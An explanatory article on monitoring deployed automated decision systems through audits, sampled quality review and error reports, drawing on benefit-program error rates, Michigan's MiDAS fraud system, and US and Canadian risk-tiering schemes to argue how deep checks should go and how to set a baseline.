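# Monitoring deployed AI systems through audits, review of sampled decisions and error reports

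## What is monitored and the three ways of checking it

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how often it is wrong on real cases after its release, whom the errors affect, and whether either is changing. Developers usually test a system before release as well, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such tests are not enough. Most are run in controlled settings that leave out the conditions of real use, and many AI systems can respond differently to the same input at different times. An organisation that lets a system decide who receives a loan or a benefit therefore needs evidence from the decisions themselves. Most of that evidence comes from audits, expert review of a sample of decisions, and error reports.

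### Decisions, errors and error rates

An automated decision is a decision about a case that a computer system makes, or prepares so fully that a person mostly confirms it. The definition covers prepared decisions because an organisation could otherwise add a clerk's signature at the end of the process and declare that nothing was automated. In a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, similarly maintained that it did only preparatory work and that the lender decided. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the court rejected this and held that SCHUFA was itself engaging in automated decision-making. The court based this partly on the fact that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI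 Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

A monitoring team need not adopt the legal definition's conditions, such as the requirement that the decision rest solely on automated processing. But it can use the court's practical observation that if staff hardly ever depart from what the system proposes, the proposal is in effect the decision. Such proposals should therefore be counted as decisions.

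A decision is wrong when it differs from the reference answer, the answer a careful, qualified reviewer reaches on the same case. O'Rourke (2025) uses a definition of this form in *Workers Denied*, a brief on unemployment insurance in the United States, where a refusal is improper if the law and the facts entitle the worker to the benefit. Even careful reviewers can be mistaken, so the reference answer is only a working standard. The error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by all decisions of the kind being counted, so it depends heavily on which kind is chosen.

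### An invented benefits agency

The example here is an invented agency whose AI system decides 40,000 benefit applications a month. Each decision is either yes or no, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Decision | Number per month | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 4,000 | 320 | 8% |
| Approvals | 36,000 | 360 | 1% |
| All decisions | 40,000 | 680 | 1.7% |

The true counts are available only because the example is invented. A real agency can only estimate them. To fill in this table, its reviewers would have to work out a reference answer for all 40,000 cases, which amounts to redoing the whole month's work.

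The system's overall accuracy of 98.3% is correct, but it mostly reflects approvals, which make up nine-tenths of the decisions. Refusals make up the other tenth and account for 47% of the errors. If wrong refusals rose from 320 to 480 in a month while wrong approvals fell from 360 to 200, the total would still be 680 and the accuracy would still be 98.3%. A manager who followed only the overall figure would not notice that 12% of refusals were now wrong. Accuracy is also a weak test when most applicants qualify. In the original counts, 35,960 of the 40,000 applicants are entitled to the benefit (35,640 rightly approved and 320 wrongly refused), so a system that approved everybody would be right 89.9% of the time.

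Even "the error rate for refusals" can mean two things. It can mean the share of refused applicants who were entitled to the benefit, here 8%, which indicates how far to trust a refusal. It can also mean the share of eligible applicants whom the system refused, here 320 out of 35,960, or about 0.9%, which is the risk an eligible applicant runs. An agency that publishes either figure has to state which group it divided by.

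The errors also affect people differently. O'Rourke points out that a wrongly refused worker must find money for rent and food in the meantime, even if an appeal later succeeds, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the agency money. This is one reason to check some decisions more thoroughly than others.

SNAP, the US food-aid programme, has separate error rates for households that received benefits and for households whose benefits a state refused, suspended or ended. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) put the first, called the payment error rate, at 10.93% for fiscal year 2024. USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) puts the second at 43.81% for the same year. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the second also counts faulty notices and missed procedures. The second rate also varies widely by state, from 7.07% in South Dakota to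 82.30% in Georgia.

### Wrong outcomes, faulty processes and repeating faults

The food-aid figures include many cases in which the state reached the right decision in the wrong way. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 44.5% error rate for fiscal year 2023. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and the information was insufficient in another 2%. That leaves at least a quarter of all cases in which the state properly refused or cut off the household but sent an unclear notice, acted late or skipped a required step. These faults still matter because a person who receives an unintelligible notice cannot easily tell whether to appeal, and a process that gave the right answer once may not do so next time.

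A program with a bad rule can also make the same mistake every time the rule applies, whereas human caseworkers make a variety of mistakes. If the invented agency's system treated a one-off back payment as regular monthly income, it could refuse every applicant whom the extra income pushed over the limit. A caseworker who corrected one refusal on appeal would leave the rest in place. The remedy is to fix the rule, then search past decisions for everyone it affected.

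O'Rourke's figures for California in 2023 show how much the share of decisions with errors can differ from the share that are wrong. They concern human administration, not an AI system, and cover "monetary" refusals, which a state issues when a worker has earned too little over a set past period. Federal reviewers found an error in 97.45% of these refusals, but only 25.58% were improper. Before refusing, the state may have to check whether the worker qualifies on more recent wages. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were failures in this procedure that left the refusal correct, which explains most of the gap. Both figures are needed to see that most of the refusals were correct even though a required step was going wrong in most of the files.

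The improper refusals were also concentrated in cases where somebody had recalculated the worker's earnings. In about 72% of cases nobody had, and 1.72% of those refusals were improper. In nearly all the rest somebody had, and more than four in five of those refusals were improper. This looks like a repeating fault, but the sample included only 39 cases in the second group, and O'Rourke suggests that recalculation may be more common when the facts are difficult, so an investigator would treat the pattern as a starting point.

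### Audit, quality review and error reports

In an audit, people who did not build or run the system examine it, and the controls around it, against stated criteria. At the benefits agency, auditors might read the eligibility rules in the software, check who approved the last change to them, and ask whether each refusal notice gives a reason. They are well placed to find a faulty process, or a repeating fault that is visible in a rule, but they cannot tell how many of last month's refusals were wrong unless they also examine a sample of them. They are also limited by their access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that an organisation's internal teams can inspect the training data and the model, while outside researchers usually see only inputs and outputs. The choice of criteria can determine the result, as the paper illustrates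 with COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants because its false positive rates (how often it flagged people who did not go on to reoffend) differed by race. The developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in every group. The two sides were dividing by different totals, much as with the 8% and the 0.9% above, and neither analysis could settle which standard the tool should meet.

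Quality review is the re-examination of individual decisions by qualified reviewers to check whether they were right. It is the only one of the three methods that yields an error rate for all decisions, provided that the reviewers draw the cases at random. The federal check on refused unemployment claims, which produced the California figures, works this way. According to O'Rourke, the US Department of Labor samples three types of refusal separately in each state, and its investigators conduct new interviews and collect new data as well as reading the file. A reviewer who sees only what the original decision-maker saw will repeat any error that came from a missing document. Reviewers can also record procedural faults, and a cluster of similar errors may help them find a recurring fault. They are likely to miss rare faults, since a problem that affects one decision in ten thousand will usually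 be absent from a sample of a few hundred. The federal investigators examine only the category of refusal that the state used (past earnings, the reason for losing the job, or continuing conditions such as looking for work), so they do not check the worker's eligibility under the other two. If the state was right to refuse a worker but did so for the wrong reason, the case counts as a proper refusal with an error on the file.

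An error report is any notice that a decision or action was wrong, whether it comes from an affected person, a member of staff, a developer or an outsider. Because nobody selects these cases in advance, a single report can expose a rare or new fault that no auditor had a criterion for and no sample included. Vadlamani and colleagues credit users with bringing up unexpected failures in everyday use. Reports do not give an error rate, because many errors go unreported. Some of the agency's 320 wrongly refused applicants will appeal, but the 360 it wrongly approved have little reason to report the mistake, so reports alone would make it appear that almost all of the system's errors are wrongful refusals. People are also unlikely to report a fault in a process they never see, such as a skipped check behind a correct refusal.

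### Where practice stands

Rao and colleagues carried out the broadest recent survey of this field for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They expanded an initial set of 23 papers to 87. Between April and May 2025, the Center also held three workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by theme. The survey records what practitioners do and find difficult, but it does not measure how well any method works.

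Rao and colleagues found that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Several of the gaps bear directly on error rates. Practitioners lack good reference answers to score live decisions against, which often arrive late, are expensive or never come. They also have no settled way to establish a baseline, or to decide how far from it results must move before they act. One attendee asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list that among the open questions.

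They also pass on a suggestion that useful research may already exist outside AI, under other names. The food-aid and unemployment programmes, for example, had to define an error, sample refusals separately and tell a wrong outcome from a wrong procedure, and none of that depends on whether a person or a model made the decision.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories but do not assign methods to them. They treat incident monitoring, the technique closest to error reporting, as one that applies to all six. The last column below is therefore a judgement about where audits, quality review and error reports contribute most.

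| Category | Question | Contribution of the three methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Main use: quality review supplies the error rate, and reports add faults that the sample missed |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Main use: audits, with procedural findings from quality review |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Partial: reports and complaints, and audits of how staff use the output |
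| Operational | Does the service run consistently across its infrastructure? | Slight: mostly a matter for technical logs |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Slight, unless auditors test for it |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Slight: needs longer and wider studies |

Auditors can check any of the six, and Vadlamani and colleagues describe a type of audit for each. But most of what an agency learns from checking its decisions will concern functionality and compliance. The hypothetical agency could hold its error rate at 1.7% for a year and be unable to tell from that figure whether an intruder had been copying its applicants' files.

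## Deciding how deep the checks should go

### Starting from a complete list

An organisation can check only the systems it knows about, so it needs a complete list before it decides how thoroughly to check each one. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report every year on their "high-risk automated decision systems", meaning systems that assist or replace human discretionary decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, work, credit or health care. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, the agencies reported none on their first attempt, in 2025, and six in 2026. Some of the six were old, including COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that the corrections department had been using for at least ten years.

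The state's technology department attributed the increase to closer questioning in the second year, when its staff evaluated the agencies' answers more thoroughly, met with the agencies and asked about their systems. Its report also names six systems that no longer count as high-risk, including one that analyses bills for the Department of Finance. The list still omits the state's generative AI pilot projects, including Poppy, an assistant that drafts documents and researches policy for state employees.

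It is unclear why the first answers were wrong, but a manager could honestly answer "none" under the legal definition. The manager may believe that staff still make the decision, or that the law doesn't cover a scoring tool bought years ago. It is probably better to ask which programs produce a score, a flag or a recommendation about a person, and how often staff depart from it. Somebody outside the department can then decide which programs matter. For each system, the list should record what it decides, how many decisions it makes a month, whether its rules are fixed or learned, which other systems supply its data, when it last changed, and what happens to a person whose case it gets wrong. The depth of the checks depends on these facts.

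### Why complexity calls for deeper checks

Complexity here means how hard it is to predict a system's behaviour from its design. Suppose the invented benefits agency also has a program that sets a fee from ten yes/no answers. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If a clerk needs five minutes to work out the correct fee for each one, checking them all takes about 85 hours, after which the agency knows whether the program is right in every possible case. With thirty yes/no answers, there are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A computer could run all of them, but somebody would still have to work out the correct fees, which at five minutes each would take nearly 50,000 working years. The agency would have to test a selection and assume that the program handles the rest in the same way.

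How safe that assumption is depends on the system's design as well as the number of inputs. If the thirty answers feed three separate rules of ten answers each, and no rule affects another, then 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 tests cover everything. Anyone who can read the rules can confirm this. A learned model takes its behaviour from patterns in past cases, and any input may alter the effect of any other. Usually nobody can tell which ones do, so testers can't reduce the number of tests in this way. If the model also reads free text, such as an applicant's letter, listing every combination is impractical.

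When a system has no written rules to inspect, the agency must rely more on reviewing real decisions. Reviewers can still estimate the error rate from a random sample, because they don't need to know how the system reached its answers. But a random sample is much less useful for finding where the errors are. If 40 of the agency's 40,000 monthly applicants share an unusual mix of circumstances and the system gets every one of them wrong, a random sample of 400 decisions will on average include fewer than one of these cases. If the system had written rules, an auditor might spot the problem by reading them.

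Long chains of steps make matters worse. A language-model agent is a system in which a model that reads and writes text carries out a series of actions by itself. To handle a benefit application it might take twenty steps, such as reading the form, extracting the income, looking up the employer and drafting the letter. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and any wrong step spoils the result, the share of cases with a wrong result is

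1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The total error rate depends on how much the steps' errors overlap. It could be as low as 1% if every step fails on the same difficult applications, and it is 20% if no two steps fail on the same one. A later step may also catch an earlier mistake. But under the original assumptions, an agency that wanted a final error rate of 1% would need each step to fail only about once in 2,000 times, and confirming a rate that low for all twenty steps takes a great deal of testing. It is usually more practical to review whole cases from application to letter, and to keep a log of the steps so that reviewers can trace a wrong result to its source.

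Test results apply only to the version the agency tested. If the supplier updates the model every month, an annual review covers one version in twelve. With fixed rules, a developer can often show that a change affects only certain cases, such as applicants with a second job, and retest only those. Retraining a learned model can change its answers in any case, including those nobody meant to change. The agency therefore has to repeat its tests after each update, and it needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates.

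Finally, systems that share data tend to fail together. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong refusals. If they work independently, together they miss only 1% of them. But if both take the applicant's income from the same faulty feed, they may miss the same refusals, in which case the second check adds nothing. A team that examines each system on its own can easily overlook this, so the list has to record where the data come from.

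### The objection from simple systems: MiDAS

The history of automated government decisions gives serious reason to check even simple systems closely. *Technology and Public Law* recounts how Australia's "Robodebt" scheme miscalculated the debts of more than 600,000 people because its method was wrong. The best-documented American example is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's unemployment agency used from October 2013 to August 2015 to find and punish benefit fraud without human review.

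MiDAS ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency itself had written. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's wage records did not match a worker's claim, the program sent the worker a questionnaire. Workers had 10 days to reply if they used the online service and 14 if they used paper. The program had no way to establish intent, but if no reply came in time, it recorded that the worker had knowingly deceived the agency. It did the same if the worker ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

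The program then automatically issued notices and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid sum. If the worker did not appeal within 30 days, the program began collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds. The agency could then garnish wages. One of the plaintiffs, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

Many of the mismatches that started this process were doubtful. Bridge Michigan describes a practice called income spreading, in which the computer treated occasional earnings as if the worker had earned them evenly across a quarter. For example, a worker might earn $3,000 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other nine. The computer would spread the earnings across all 13 weeks, at about $231 a week, so the worker would appear to have been paid while claiming benefits.

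A failure to reply was also poor evidence of fraud. The system reviewed old claims, some dating back to 2007, and people who have stopped claiming tend to stop checking their benefit accounts. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), told the agency that he had missed its messages for this reason. The agency intercepted his tax refunds before it reversed its decision and returned the money.

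#### What the look-back review found

After complaints from claimants, lawyers and a member of Congress, the agency carried out a look-back review, re-examining past decisions to find and correct errors. The first results came out in December 2016. The agency had re-examined 22,427 automated fraud findings, according to the AI Incident Database, and by its own count about 93% of them (nearly 21,000) were wrong. These were only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), so the 93% error rate may not apply to all of the findings.

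*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives fuller figures for 62,784 cases where the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

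Together these come to roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A later class action over the wrongful accusations ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

In most of the reversed cases, the worker had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. It might have looked fairly accurate if the agency had scored it only on whether an overpayment existed. But the penalty depended on intent, so the reference answer had to cover intent too.

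The second row of the table suggests that human review is not a sufficient safeguard. Findings that had passed through an investigator held up better, but the agency still reversed 44% of them. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the agency presumably referred cases for a reason. Still, the court noted that staff could make fraud findings by applying the same logic trees as the program, in which case they would repeat any errors in those rules.

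#### How little checking it would have taken

Once a case had been flagged, the outcome depended on whether the worker's reply arrived in time and which boxes the worker had ticked. Before launch, a reviewer with the logic trees and the questionnaire could have applied the rules to an imaginary worker who makes an honest mistake, moves house and never sees the letter. Under the rules, that worker is judged to have committed deliberate fraud. This check needs no data and very little time.

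Checking a small sample of real decisions would have taken little more effort. If 85% of the automated findings were wrong, the chance that a random ten would include fewer than five wrong ones is about 1 in 700. A small sample is enough to discover that most of a system's decisions are wrong, though measuring a low error rate precisely or detecting a small change requires a large one.

The agency also had warnings from outside. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained for *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* show appeal judges throwing out fraud findings from the spring of 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic decisions. One judge wrote that a notice was wrong because MiDAS could not read the fact-finding information. The state's fund of penalties and interest also grew conspicuously, from a little over $3 million in 2011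 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public.

MiDAS's rules were simple, but the same records show that the $47 million system around them was not. They suggest that some data went missing or became corrupted when the agency moved it from a 30-year-old mainframe, though officials would neither confirm nor deny this. Documents that claimants faxed went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read, and one judge reversed a fraud finding against a man whose form had ended up there. MiDAS could therefore treat a worker who replied on time as not having replied, a second fault that an auditor who read only the rules would have missed.

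### What complexity and stakes each contribute

MiDAS refutes the idea that complexity alone should set the depth of the checks. It does not refute the argument that complex systems are harder to check. What was missing from that argument is stakes: how much harm a wrong decision does, to how many people, and how hard it is to undo. The expected harm from a system is roughly

number of decisions × error rate × harm per wrong decision.

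The first and last terms describe the stakes. Complexity mostly affects how well anyone can know the middle term, the error rate. A thoroughly tested fee calculator has an error rate close to zero, apart from faults in its data. For a learned model, the agency has only an estimate, which may be out of date.

The agency should therefore use the stakes to decide how much evidence it needs, how independent the reviewers should be, and whether a person must confirm a decision before it takes effect. It should use complexity to decide what kind of evidence is sufficient and how often to renew it. In MiDAS the stakes were very high and the rules were easy to read, so the right check required a high standard of proof but little work to carry out.

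Complex systems that need only light checks are common too. Suppose the invented agency uses a learned model to sort 40,000 incoming letters a month, and the model sends 5% to the wrong desk. That is 2,000 errors a month, far more than the benefit system's 680, but if a clerk can redirect each letter in two minutes, fixing them takes only about 67 hours. Although the sorter is more complex than MiDAS, a monthly count of redirected letters is probably enough for letters without legal deadlines. Letters with legal deadlines need a closer check, because a two-day delay could make somebody lose the chance to appeal.

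### Two official schemes

Regulators have tried to turn these considerations into procedures. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, to replace guidance from 2011. It separates a model's complexity from the stakes of using it. A model's "inherent risk" reflects its complexity, assumptions, input quality and data limits. Its "exposure" is how much the output matters to the bank's business, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Its "purpose" is what the bank uses it for, and a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. Exposure and purpose together determine "materiality", and overall risk is inherent risk considered in light of materiality.

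If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do no more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous oversight. The regulators also ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on one another or share data and assumptions, since such models can fail together.

The guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes fixed rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider new and quickly changing. It would therefore not cover a system like MiDAS or a language-model agent that handles whole cases. The regulators expect banks to govern such tools under their general risk management but do not describe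 how.

A public agency that borrowed the scheme would also have to change what it measures, because the regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing an applicant may cost the agency nothing unless someone sues.

Canada's scheme starts with how a system affects people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems, expressly including rule-based ones, that make or assist administrative decisions about clients. Before launch, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the weighted questions cover design, algorithm, type of decision, impact and data, so the score reflects the system's complexity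 as well as its stakes. Systems at levels 2, 3 and 4 require peer review by outside experts before they go into use.

The main requirements by level are as follows, in the wording of the directive that took effect in 2023.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical impact | Little or none; reversible and brief | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Very high; irreversible and perpetual |
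| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation | Notice, plus published documentation |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
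| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The directive keeps the four levels and peer review from level 2, but a department should check the amended text for its detailed duties.

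The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has a rule worth copying. A department cannot lower a system's impact level by carrying out the safeguards that level requires. Otherwise it could appoint a human reviewer, declare the system low-impact and then drop the reviewer. The level changes only when the department completes a new assessment with updated information about the project. Departments must also update their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

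A scheme like this would have covered MiDAS, and might well have placed it at level 3 because it led to penalties, seized refunds and garnished wages. At that level, at least one outside expert would have had to examine it before launch, and a person would have had to make each final decision. Given Michigan's 44% reversal rate, having a person make the final decision would probably not have been enough on its own.

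The two schemes are most useful for ranking systems and deciding who must approve them, and much less useful for the daily work of monitoring. Under SR 26-2, the frequency and scope of monitoring depend on the model, the available data and materiality. The 2023 text of the Canadian directive requires departments to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" but does not set the schedule or the number of decisions to examine, so an agency has to decide these itself.

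### Matching the checks to the system

The next table illustrates how the invented agency might do this for three systems. It is a judgement based on the arguments above, and neither official scheme prescribes it.

| System and assumed stakes | What to review | How often | By whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-rule fee calculator. Fees are small and refundable | Every branch of the rules, amounts just above and below each limit, and a few real cases to check the incoming data | Rules before launch and after every change; real cases once a year | A fees specialist who did not write the program |
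| Statistical risk score. A high score sends an application to a caseworker for closer checks | Random samples of high-scoring and low-scoring applications, with error rates for different groups of applicants | Monthly, and again after each retraining | Caseworkers who cannot see the score, and a statistician from outside the development team |
| Language-model agent handling whole cases. It grants or refuses benefits | Random samples of complete cases, drawn separately for refusals and approvals; the log of steps in each wrong case; a fixed set of test cases | Samples weekly; test cases after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools | Senior caseworkers, with a yearly audit by outsiders |

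The low-scoring applications in the second row are easy to forget. If caseworkers look only at the applications the score flags, they will learn how often it raises a false alarm but not what it misses.

The assumed stakes matter as much as the type of system. If an unpaid fee led automatically to a wage deduction, a yearly look at a few real cases would no longer be adequate, even though the calculator would be no more complex. The agency would want a person to check each deduction before it was made, at least until it had good evidence that the fees, the data and the letters were right. Conversely, if the agent only drafted summaries that caseworkers compared with the original documents, a smaller sample might be enough, once the agency had confirmed that the caseworkers were making the comparison.

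### The cost of checking too much

Giving every system the deepest check can take so much staff time that there is little reason left to automate. Suppose a review takes half an hour and a full-time reviewer works 150 hours a month. Reviewing all 40,000 of the agency's benefit decisions would take 20,000 hours, or a month's work for about 133 reviewers.

The cost of finding each error varies a great deal within that total, even if one assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see.

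| Decisions reviewed | Hours per month | Errors found | Hours per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,000 refusals | 2,000 | 320 | 6.25 |
| All 36,000 approvals | 18,000 | 360 | 50 |
| Random 400 refusals | 200 | About 32 | 6.25 |

Checking every refusal would take between 13 and 14 reviewers. That may well be worth paying for, since each of the 320 errors leaves an eligible person without money for rent or food. Checking every approval costs eight times as much per error, and the typical error is an overpayment, so a sample is better for approvals unless the sums are large. For refusals, the random sample of 400 would give an estimate of the error rate but leave about 288 wrongly refused people undiscovered, so the agency has to decide whether it wants to measure errors or try to correct all of them.

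Deeper checks have drawbacks besides their expense. If reviewers examine decisions before they take effect, every applicant waits longer, including those whose cases were decided correctly. Reviewers who see one correct approval after another may start to confirm them without reading closely. Heavy duties can also discourage honest reporting, because a department that expects months of paperwork for any system called high-risk has a reason to label it something else. There is no evidence that this explains California's empty first list, but it is a reason to keep the requirements for the lowest tier light, as both the Canadian and the American schemes do.

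An agency should also be willing to reduce its checks once several reviews in a row have found few errors and the system, its data and its use have not changed. A long period with few reported errors is not enough by itself, because a team that has stopped looking will also find few errors. The agency should keep reviewing a small random sample of decisions and return to the fuller review when the supplier replaces the model, a new group of applicants arrives, or staff begin to use the output for something else.

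## Testing before release and setting a baseline

To tell whether a system has become worse, an agency needs a baseline, which is a measurement of how well the system did at the start. The agency first defines what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. It then collects test cases with reference answers and runs the system on them. Next, it runs the system on live applications for a while without letting the output affect anyone. Finally, it records the results and sets the values that will trigger action later. The agency has to define errors before testing because, once it has seen the results, it will be tempted to choose definitions that make the system look good.

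### Defining errors and how serious they are

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a learned model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, shows how much depends on how an error is defined. One kind of error is a wrong flag, where the model picks out an application that did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives three ways of counting wrong flags in the city's original model.

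| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the first two measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and on the third it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all three when the groups differ in how many applications really need investigating, so the agency has to choose among them and should write down its reasons.

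It also has to rank its errors. The invented benefits agency might use four classes.

| Class | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Critical | Refusing an eligible applicant who has no other income |
| Serious | Refusing any other eligible applicant |
| Moderate | Approving somebody who is not entitled |
| Minor | Reaching the right decision but sending an unclear notice |

An error's class depends on its consequences. A wrong approval is more serious if the agency later demands the money back from someone who has spent it. Before the test, the agency should set the highest error rate it would accept in each class. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* points out that deciding which error rates are acceptable involves value judgments, which is a good reason for the official responsible for the benefit, rather than the developers, to approve the limits.

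### Assembling the test cases

The agency needs two sets of test cases and should report their results separately. The first is a random sample of recent applications, which it uses to estimate the error rate. The second contains difficult cases, such as incomes just above the limit, unusual households and applications that earlier systems got wrong. These help the agency find faults, but it can't use them to estimate the overall error rate because they were chosen for being difficult.

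Qualified reviewers should work out the reference answers from scratch. If the agency reuses its old decisions, a system that repeats the mistakes in them will be marked correct. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past investigations, and the city admitted that its labels for these cases were open to subjective interpretation. The training cases also differed from those the model would be used on. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population.

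Developers should not see the first set. If they correct the system until it passes a particular 300 cases, passing those cases shows only that the corrections worked.

### How many clean cases support a claim

Suppose the system gets every one of n randomly drawn cases right. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If each case has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

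(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher error rate, so the agency can reject all higher rates at the 95% level. The last column below assumes half an hour per case and 150 working hours a month, as before.

| Random cases, no errors | Claim supported | Work for one reviewer |
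| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Error rate below 10% | 2 days |
| 300 | Error rate below 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | Error rate below 0.1% | 10 months |

A system needs a true error rate well below 1% to have a good chance of passing a test that requires 300 cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it will pass only about 22% of the time. If the test permits one mistake, the agency needs 473 cases to support "below 1%". The agency should fix the number of cases and permitted mistakes beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the system passes, its chance of wrongly approving a bad system will rise above the intended 5%.

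The benefits agency's system is wrong in 1.7% of all decisions, so 300 test cases are unlikely to be free of errors, and the rule is of little use for the overall error rate. It is more useful for critical errors. The agency might require that these occur in fewer than one in a thousand decisions, and it would then need 3,000 cases without one.

The derivation fails if the test cases are not representative of real applications. Suppose 80% of applications are straightforward and the system gets 0.1% of them wrong, while the other 20% have missing papers or irregular incomes and it gets 8.1% of those wrong. The overall error rate is then 1.7%, as before. If the testers use 300 straightforward applications, the system has a 74% chance of making no errors, and the agency will then wrongly claim that the error rate is "below 1%". With 300 applications drawn at random from all of them, the chance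 of that mistake is about 0.6%. Testing 3,000 straightforward applications would not solve the problem, because the result would only support a stronger claim about straightforward applications.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. Three hundred applications made from ten templates, with the names and amounts changed, may provide little more information than ten independent cases. Running 300 applications ten times each also doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases.

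### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the system receives real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees or acts on its output while the case is open. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. At each of 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024, a model predicted how long the child would stay. The team stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and compared them, month by month, with the actual lengths of stay.

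The hospital learned the right answer when the child went home, but the benefits agency would have to pay reviewers to determine it. They need to check a random sample of the applications on which the system and the caseworkers agreed, as well as the disagreements, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose the two disagree on 1,500 of a month's 40,000 applications. Each decision is yes or no, so one side must be wrong every time, and reviewers find that the system was wrong in 500 cases and the caseworkers in 1,000. Reviewing only these disagreements would save money, but it would put the system's error rate at 1.25%. If both made the same mistake in another 180 cases, the true rate is 1.7%. The sample of agreements has to be fairly large, because 400 of them would include only about two of the shared mistakes.

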